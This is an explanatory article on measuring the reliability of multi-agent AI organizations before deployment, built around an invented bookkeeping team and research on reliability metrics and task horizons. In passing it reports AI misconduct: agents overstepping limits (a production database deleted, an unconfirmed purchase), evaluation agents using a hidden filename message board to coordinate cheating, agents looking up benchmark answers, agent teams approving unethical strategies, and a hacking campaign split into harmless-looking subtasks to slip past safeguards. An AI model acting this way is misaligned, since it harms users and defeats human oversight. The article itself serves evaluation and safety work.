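# How to measure the reliability of a multi-agent AI organization before giving it real work

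## What an agent organization is and why testing its members is not enough

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own actions. It takes an action, such as reading a document, querying a database or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. An agent organization is a group of AI agents that divide an ongoing job, exchange messages and share records. Companies already use groups of agents for research, software engineering, data analysis and customer service. Before a company gives such a group real work, it needs some idea of how often the group will make mistakes and how serious they will be. Most published tests examine one model working alone, but a group can behave differently from any of the models in it.

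### Agents, roles and layouts

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent as a language model plus the software around it: tools, a memory and protocols for communicating. An agent adapts to what it finds instead of following a set plan, so it can handle more varied work but is harder to predict.

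Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write the same idea as a loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step *t*, the agent has a history *h*ₜ of what it has done and seen. The language model supplies a decision function π that turns this history into an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment *E* returns an observation, *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ). The software appends the action and the observation to the history, and the loop repeats. If the history becomes longer than the model can read at once, the software cuts part of it, and the model chooses its next action from an incomplete record.

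In an organization, each agent also has a role, such as searching, writing or checking, which is usually set by a written prompt. The agents send one another messages or tickets, and they read and change shared records such as a codebase or a ledger. Some organizations have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the job, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. In others, the agents are peers and decide among themselves how to divide the work.

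Kim and colleagues compare five standard layouts. In the single-agent layout, one agent does the whole job in one loop and sees the full history. In the independent layout, several agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized layout, an orchestrator directs the workers, which communicate only with it. In the decentralized layout, every agent can message every other, and they discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus. The hybrid layout has an orchestrator but also lets workers exchange some messages directly.

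Two organizations with the same layout can still differ in what each agent sees. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's report on its tests of the model, describes two arrangements. In one, all team members saw the full task description. In the other, a lead agent created helpers that saw only the instructions the lead wrote for them. Such a helper cannot take account of a condition that the lead left out.

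### A bookkeeping team

An invented firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and has five agents keep its books. The intake agent reads each invoice and copies the supplier, date and amount into a shared table. The coding agent assigns ("codes") the invoice to an account in the ledger. The reconciliation agent compares the ledger with purchase orders and bank statements. The review agent checks entries before they become final. The manager agent assigns the work, handles exceptions and reports to the firm's owner. The four workers can also ask one another questions, so the layout is hybrid. The natural comparison is a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent with the same job, tools and budget.

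Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect that can cause an error, such as an instruction to the coding agent that omits the rule for rent paid in advance. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as a ledger that shows a whole year's rent as an expense for January. A failure happens when the wrong state affects somebody outside the system, as when the owner sends the bank a profit figure for January that is too low. The fault may have no effect for months if there is no prepaid rent to record, and the review agent may correct an error before anyone relies on it. A team that makes many errors and catches nearly all of them can therefore fail less often than a team that makes few and catches none.

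Reid and colleagues add a distinction from risk management. A failure mode is a way a system can fail, while a risk also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. Posting an invoice twice is a failure mode, and how much the firm should worry about it depends on how often it happens and whether the supplier would return the money.

A system can also be capable without being reliable. Capability is what a system can do when things go well, and reliability is how consistently it does it under stated conditions and over a stated period. The invented team may be able to code every type of invoice the firm receives and still miscode 2% of them, or 20 a month. Real test results show a similar gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,235 legal tasks, each graded against a long list of criteria. The model met 90.81% of the criteria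 on average, but met all of them in only 19.09% of the tasks.

### Why good members can make a bad organization

Suppose that 120 of the invented firm's invoices come from abroad. The intake agent copies each amount exactly as it appears, and the coding agent posts every amount in the firm's own currency. Both are following their instructions, yet the ledger ends up with 120 wrong amounts. An evaluator who tests each agent separately finds no mistakes, because the fault lies in the handover, which neither test includes.

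Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six failure modes that can occur even when a single owner configures and controls the whole group. One agent's unreliable output can spread through the rest. Messages can lose or distort information. Agents that run on similar models can share a weakness and fail on the same input. Agents can go along with one another's mistakes instead of judging independently. They can also act on false assumptions about what another agent knows. Agents that each pursue a sensible local goal can produce a poor result together. For example, an intake agent with a speed target may leave the slow cases for the agents downstream.

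The way agents are arranged can by itself make a large difference to performance. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, giving single agents and teams the same tools, task prompts and computing budget. On a test of financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 for single agents to 0.631 for centralized teams. On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, it fell from 0.568 for single agents to 0.170 for independent teams, and the other team layouts also did worse than the single agent. The full records of the runs suggest why. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used up its budget on messages. Financial analysis, by contrast, splits into parts that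 several agents can work on at once. Bookkeeping partly resembles both tasks, because invoices are mostly separate from one another but each goes through a fixed sequence of steps.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that many safety properties also don't carry over from members to the group. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as corrigibility (readiness to accept correction from humans), and it may have a dangerous capability that no member has. Anderson's clearest case is the hacking group GTG-1002, which used Claude for espionage, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave those to other Claude agents. Safeguards that judged each subtask separately missed the purpose of the campaign.

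A second case is harder to interpret. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. Anderson thinks the group made the agents' misconduct worse, but notes that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weakened refusals. The incident therefore suggests that misconduct can spread among agents, but it is poor evidence of how often that would happen in an office.

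### The same model alone and in a team

For *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 tasks based on ordinary business work, in which a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct. They gave each task both to a single agent and to an organization of agents running on the same model.

Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal. Shen and colleagues modeled them on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market presence and profit margins, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate their deliberations.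 The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would draw the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to draw more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

A language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics grade used eight criteria that the researchers adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, so they claim only that a proposal with a low ethics score departs from that document. For the software, they counted the misinformation it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

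With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents declined the job more often, and a refusal received the top ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Crowdworkers who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also scored single agents higher, at 0.72 on average against 0.38 for organizations on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic grader gave 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat wider gap, and its scores agreed only moderately with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.57), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

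Judging from the transcripts, there are two likely causes. First, agents with a narrow assignment, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, whereas a single agent that saw the whole problem always did. Second, agents that objected had little effect. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off, so the bookkeeping firm can't treat the presence of a review agent as evidence that work gets reviewed.

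Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap depended little on their structure. But the gap varied greatly with the model. The table shows how organizations differed from single agents with Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, on scores from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
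| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The newer model nearly closed the ethics gap in two settings but left it unchanged in the third. In the two settings where the gap nearly closed, the team also lost most of its business advantage, which removed much of the reason to use a team on those tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a team and as a single agent, and the two differed in only some scenarios. With GPT-5-mini, the single agent was far more effective because agents in the organization often could not format their emails correctly. Teams therefore do not always behave worse than single agents, and an evaluator cannot predict the effect from how the model scores when tested alone. The evaluator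 has to run the team itself on tasks close to the job it will do.

### What developers report about groups

Developers publish few results of that kind. In August 2026, Anderson counted only two sorts of multi-agent evaluation in system cards: some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses. That count omits a result in the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic reported that a multi-agent system scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, against 83.73% for the best single agent. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6% on the same benchmark, 3.1 points above the best single-agent result. The team finished 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large budget, but at a higher cost.

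The cards published since August differ somewhat from the earlier ones. For Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic tested teams only on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. Five agents reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, adds a section on unintended communication between agents, with one part on proactive searches and another on engagement with messages from external agents. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's card for those two models, listed a section headed "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that Anthropic too has added a test related to swarms.

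OpenAI's new section covers unintended contact between agents, a reasonable priority after the Hugging Face incident. The bookkeeping team's messages are all intended, and its owner needs to know how many errors the team makes, how many another agent corrects, and how many reach the bank or the tax office. Anthropic's multi-agent results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cover score, speed, tokens and cost, but not these figures, so the firm will have to measure them on its own team.

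## Stating what the organization must be shown to do

Before the firm measures anything, it needs to write down what the measurements have to show. "Reliable" is too vague to test, because a team may be reliable enough to draft entries for a bookkeeper but far too unreliable to send payments. The statement should come before the tests because an owner who already knows that the team got 9 invoices in 1,000 wrong may decide that 10 was acceptable all along.

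### The parts of a reliability claim

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition does not yet fit AI agents in general. The definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed set of conditions. But an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. A firm handing over a single job, such as processing invoices, can apply the definition more easily because it knows what its invoices look like and can decide what counts as a failure and what the agents may access.

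A usable claim specifies the unit of work, the horizon (how long the work runs while later steps still depend on earlier ones), the powers the agents receive, and which of their actions are reversible. It also defines a serious failure and states the failure rate the firm will tolerate and the confidence the firm requires. A claim for the bookkeeping team, with invented limits, could read as follows.

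> The five-agent team will record, code and reconcile the firm's supplier invoices, about 1,000 a month of the kinds the firm received last year, and close the books each month for three months. It will refer at most 50 invoices a month to the owner. It may read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and bank statements, write to the ledger, email suppliers with questions and draft payments. Its access does not let it release a payment, change a supplier's bank details or file a tax return. It can reverse a ledger entry until the month closes, but it cannot take back an email, and the firm may be unable to recover a payment. At most 5 invoices in 1,000 will be wrong in the closed books. At most 1 invoice in 10,000 will lead to a serious failure, meaning an unrecoverable loss above $5,000, a false tax return, or a profit figure sent to the bank that is wrong by more than 5%. The firm will accept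 that the team meets each limit only if the evidence supports this with 95% confidence.

A team's measured reliability depends heavily on whether it is judged by the invoice or by the month. If errors occur independently, a team that gets 5 in 1,000 invoices wrong handles 99.5% of them correctly but will close fewer than one month in a hundred without any error. The cap on referrals keeps a team from meeting the error limit by sending every difficult invoice to the owner. The error limit applies to the closed books, so the team can correct mistakes before closing. If the coding agent miscodes 20 invoices a month, the rest of the team has to find and fix at least 15 of them without introducing new errors.

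The claim should list the organization's powers because agents do not always obey written prohibitions. Rabanser and colleagues mention that a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The list should therefore match the permissions in the software. These powers also affect how strict the other limits need to be. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its output, but unacceptable where its output is final.

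An organization may be able to take an action that it cannot undo. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the qualities an evaluator should examine in systems that retain memory or act on the outside world. These are, roughly, the system's ability to return to a correct state and people's ability to keep control. A wrong ledger entry is recoverable for a few weeks, but an email may not be, even if it contains only words. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

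Whoever signs the claim should first calculate what the tolerated rate means in practice. For this firm, one serious failure in 10,000 invoices means one every ten months on average, and a 26% chance of at least one during the three months the claim covers. An owner who finds that chance too high can lower the rate or take away some of the powers that make serious failures possible.

The owner makes that decision. Reid and colleagues use terms from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. Risk analysis covers what an organization can measure about likelihood and impact, and risk evaluation is deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator can do the analysis, but the decision about acceptability depends on how much the firm can afford to lose, which no test of the agents will reveal. The owner also chooses the 95% confidence level, which means that a team whose true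 rate is above the limit would wrongly pass the test at most one time in twenty. This choice largely determines how many invoices the firm has to check.

### Twelve measures of an agent's behavior

Once the claim is written, the evaluator can choose what to measure. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University offer the most developed set of measures for single agents. They studied how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" narrowly to mean that failures do limited harm. They turned the four concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

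| Dimension | Metric | Question for the bookkeeping team |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the team succeed or fail in the same way each time it processes the same invoice? |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Do repeated runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions? |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Do repeated runs take the steps in a similar order? |
| Consistency | Resources | Do cost and time stay similar from run to run? |
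| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when the bank's data feed times out? |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy remains when a supplier changes its date format? |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy remains when the owner words an instruction differently? |
| Predictability | Calibration | When the team is 90% confident, is it right 90% of the time? |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Is its confidence higher on the invoices it gets right? |
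| Predictability | Brier score | How good are its confidence figures on both counts together? |
| Safety | Compliance | On what share of invoices does the team keep every rule? |
| Safety | Harm severity | When it breaks a rule, how limited is the damage? |

The researchers applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, each running as a single agent. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, then tried it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately broken tools.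 They also switched off the models' random sampling where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than those tested.

Outcome consistency starts from *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The metric is the average of this quantity over all *T* tasks:

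*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Suppose an evaluator runs four test invoices five times each, restoring the ledger to the same state before every run, and the team succeeds 5, 4, 3 and 0 times. The four values of *p* are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The consistencies are 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, which average 0.60. The team's accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A second team that got every invoice right three times out of five would have the same accuracy but a consistency of only 0.04. Only the first team's owner can learn from the results which kind of invoice to withhold from the team.

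The invoice that the first team always gets wrong gets the maximum consistency score. The researchers chose this scoring because they wanted measures that don't just repeat accuracy, but the score means little without the accuracy next to it. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of results for the oldest model in the study, lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761.

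A metric can contain a mistake. In the group's preprint, the outcome formula used a variance estimate meant for inferring a wider population from a small sample. With five runs, that estimate was 1.25 times the variance of the runs themselves. The score for any task with mixed results therefore came out below zero, and the software rounded it up to zero. A hand calculation on four invoices would have exposed the problem. Four readers noticed it, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its scores, explains the correction. Consistency figures from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

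The robustness metrics are ratios. For faults, the evaluator measures accuracy under normal conditions, Acc₀, and again while tools fail, and computes

*R* = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

In the study, each tool call had a 20% chance of an injected fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit refusal. If these faults lowered the bookkeeping team's accuracy from 96% to 84%, its fault robustness would be 0.875. Most of the tested models handled the faults well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run an entirely different search.

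For predictability, the researchers asked each agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The Brier score compares the stated confidence *c*, as a fraction, with the result *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

*P* = 1 − (1/*T*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

An agent that is 90% confident about each of ten invoices and gets nine right is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.91, but the owner can't tell which invoice to check. An agent that is 95% confident about the nine correct invoices and 30% confident about the wrong one scores 0.99, and the owner can find the error by checking only the invoice with low confidence. Recent models have improved more in calibration than in discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated or got worse.

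### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

*S* = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second factor is the average severity among the tasks with a violation. A language model reads the record of each run and grades any violations as low, medium or high severity. The researchers weight these grades 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and count only the worst violation in each task. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compliance is 0.936 and the harm score is 0.400. The agent therefore broke a rule in 0.064 of tasks, or about one in sixteen, with an average severity of 0.600. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.600 = 0.962, which looks close to perfect despite those violations.

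Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out. They argue that safety depends on whether severe violations happen at all, which an average would hide. Under their formula, an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. They therefore recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that no amount of consistency can make up for a lack of it.

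Average cost has the same weakness. Suppose one team handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets 10 wrong, and each error costs $20 to fix, for a total of $200. A second team gets only 2 wrong, for a total of $40, but once in every 10,000 invoices it drafts a payment to a fraudster, the owner approves it, and the firm loses $60,000. The second team therefore costs $6,040 a month on average. Yet a one-month trial has a 90% chance of including no such payment, and the team would then appear to cost a fifth as much as the first. Even the true average is misleading if the firm has $50,000 in the bank, because a single such payment would bankrupt it.

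According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, it is common for most of an AI agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. The bookkeeping claim therefore has a separate limit for serious failures, which the team has to meet however well it does on ordinary ones.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent was not the most accurate, with an accuracy of 74.6%. The contrast is sharper on GAIA alone, where an agent that answers 25.7% of the questions correctly scores 0.82 for reliability and one that answers 79.2% scores 0.84, according to the table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

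Comparing two OpenAI models released four months apart shows where performance improved. The older model's figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
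| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points and the confidence figures became much more useful, but consistency improved only a little. Safety fell slightly, although with 26 tasks the drop may be chance. Consistency also varies with the type of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, it is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation, which is perhaps the most relevant finding for a bookkeeping firm.

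The size of the lag is hard to interpret because accuracy and reliability are not measured on the same scale. The least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness because it had little accuracy to lose, and 0.80 for outcome consistency because it failed consistently. Since even an inaccurate agent can score this high, the reliability index was bound to move less than accuracy. The results support the narrower conclusion that a firm can't infer consistency or safety from accuracy, which is enough to justify measuring them.

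*New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, gives other reasons for caution. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, although the group settled the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy but may still be improving fast, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow that line, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if failures became rare enough, which they think would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised work with high stakes. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.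 They advise each company to build tests around its own work and data.

### From one agent to an organization

An evaluator can treat the organization as a single system and apply most of the twelve metrics unchanged. Outcome and resource consistency, the three robustness ratios and the two safety metrics work for any number of agents. The tested faults should also include a lost message and an agent that stops responding. The evaluator has to check every agent's record for broken rules, because the manager's final report may omit a worker's violation.

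Several agents act at once, so two equally good runs may contain the same steps in a different order. For the bookkeeping team, it makes sense to compare only the steps whose order matters, such as whether review comes before closing. Confidence is harder to measure. In the study, each agent rated its own work with its full history in view, but a team may have no agent that has seen everything, so the evaluator has to decide whose confidence to score. The manager agent's confidence is the natural choice because the owner will act on it, but the manager may have less information about an invoice than the agent that coded it.

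None of the metrics measures what happens between agents, which Rabanser and colleagues list as an area for open research. They ask when interaction amplifies errors and when it dampens them, since one agent can accept as fact something another made up. They also ask how to combine the outputs of agents that tend to fail together because they share training data, and how to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. Finally, they want a theory of when a group is more reliable than its members. The obvious starting point is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each is more often right than wrong and they judge independently. Agents that work in a chain or under a manager don't fit that description.

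The twelve metrics can't distinguish a team that makes few errors from one that makes many and catches nearly all of them. The two teams may produce equally good books until a software update weakens the review agent, and then only the second team will start to fail. Distinguishing them requires separate counts of errors made, corrected and missed.

### Choosing the comparison

The firm cannot tell from these figures whether 5 wrong invoices in 1,000 is a good result. It needs to compare the team with both its human bookkeeper and a single agent that has the same tools and budget. Suppose the bookkeeper leaves 8 invoices wrong, the team leaves 5, and the single agent leaves 4. The team is better than the bookkeeper, but the firm should still not use it, because the simpler system does better. The comparison with the bookkeeper is still needed, because the team and the single agent may both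 do worse than the person they would replace. On GAIA, for example, people typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, well above the best of the 15 agents.

The comparison is fair only if everyone processes the same invoices and the same grader checks all the work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the ranking of agents, and even the decision to deploy one, can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The bookkeeper's error rate is easy to underestimate, because most firms know only about the mistakes somebody noticed. If the evaluator checks every entry the team makes but trusts the bookkeeper's old books, the comparison will be biased against the team.

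The evaluator must also keep the agents from getting the answers. A Princeton group found that agents taking the GAIA test could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many had gone to websites that host copies of the test. The group closed these loopholes before its final runs. A firm that tests its agents on last year's invoices has the same problem if they can open last year's ledger on the shared drive.

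Rare losses are the hardest to compare. A bookkeeper who has handled 1,000 invoices a month for ten years has a record of 120,000, and the owner would surely remember a loss of $60,000. The AI team has no such record, so even if it matches the bookkeeper's ordinary error rate in a short trial, the firm knows very little about how often the team would make a ruinous mistake.

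## Why success on short tasks says little about months of operation

A short trial can miss rare losses, and it also leaves out much of what makes months of work difficult. The bookkeeping team will close February's books using January's balances, so a mistake in those balances carries over. A short-task benchmark is made of separate tasks that each start afresh, so an agent that gets one task wrong begins the next with clean records. How useful a benchmark score is for judging long work therefore depends on whether errors end the job, disappear when an agent corrects them, or cause more errors.

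### How small error rates compound

Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one step does not affect the chances of another. If a single failed step ruins the job, the whole job succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps without a failure, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 100 steps, it needs a success rate of 99.99% per step.

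The same formula gives the number of steps at which an agent's chance of completing a job falls to one half, *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is 69 steps for an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps and 693 for one that succeeds at 99.9%. Their scores on a short-task benchmark would differ by less than one percentage point, but the second agent can handle jobs ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short-task benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

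Most benchmarks are also too small to detect such differences. An agent that passes 100 separate tests without a failure may still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate per step, it would complete a 100-step job about 5% of the time.

### The constant-hazard model

Real jobs rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure their length in time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert needs for a task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR runs each agent six times on every task in a large set, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon measures how difficult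 a task the agent can do, not how long it can safely run unattended.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation of METR's early results. An agent may face the same risk of failure in every minute of human work that a task contains. Engineers call this risk the hazard rate, λ. If it is constant, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

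*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows directly:

*T*_q = *T*₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third (0.322) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

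A constant hazard would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better, succeeding on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) People may be better at correcting themselves, but the pattern could also come from combining the results of people with different abilities.

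### Comparing the model with METR's horizons

When Ord wrote, the best agent had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, close to the one-third ratio that a constant hazard predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six later models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The table compares the published 80% horizons with those a constant hazard predicts.

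| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Published 80% horizon | Published 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
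| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min | 0.18 |

All six published figures are lower than predicted. The uncertainty is large, and for four of the models the prediction lies within METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon. The models also attempted the same tasks, so the six results aren't independent. Still, an owner who takes a third of the headline figure as the 80% horizon will probably overestimate what the agent can do.

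A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the rest have a half-life of 10 hours. The combined 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes, about a quarter as long, even though every task has a constant hazard. METR found such a mixture in tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

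*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the success curves can't establish that agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on. The paper quotes Ord, who changed his position and concluded in February 2026 that they do fall, which would make an agent safer once it had got through the first few hours of a long job. For the type of curve METR fits, an 80% horizon below a quarter of the 50% horizon is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, and all six ratios in the table are below a quarter.

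Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, succeeding at the two-hour task is less likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found signs of a rising hazard in each of the five strongest models in the older dataset. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. None of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise on the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also can't separate a risk that grows during a task from a tendency for longer tasks to be harder per minute. The evidence for a rising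 hazard is therefore weak, but Zhao found no evidence of a falling one either.

The uncertainty about the curve matters most at the reliability a business needs. For the early Mythos Preview, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes, while extending the type of curve METR fits gives about three and a half minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

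### Where the horizon figures stop being useful

METR has since extended its measurements in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, if the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon.

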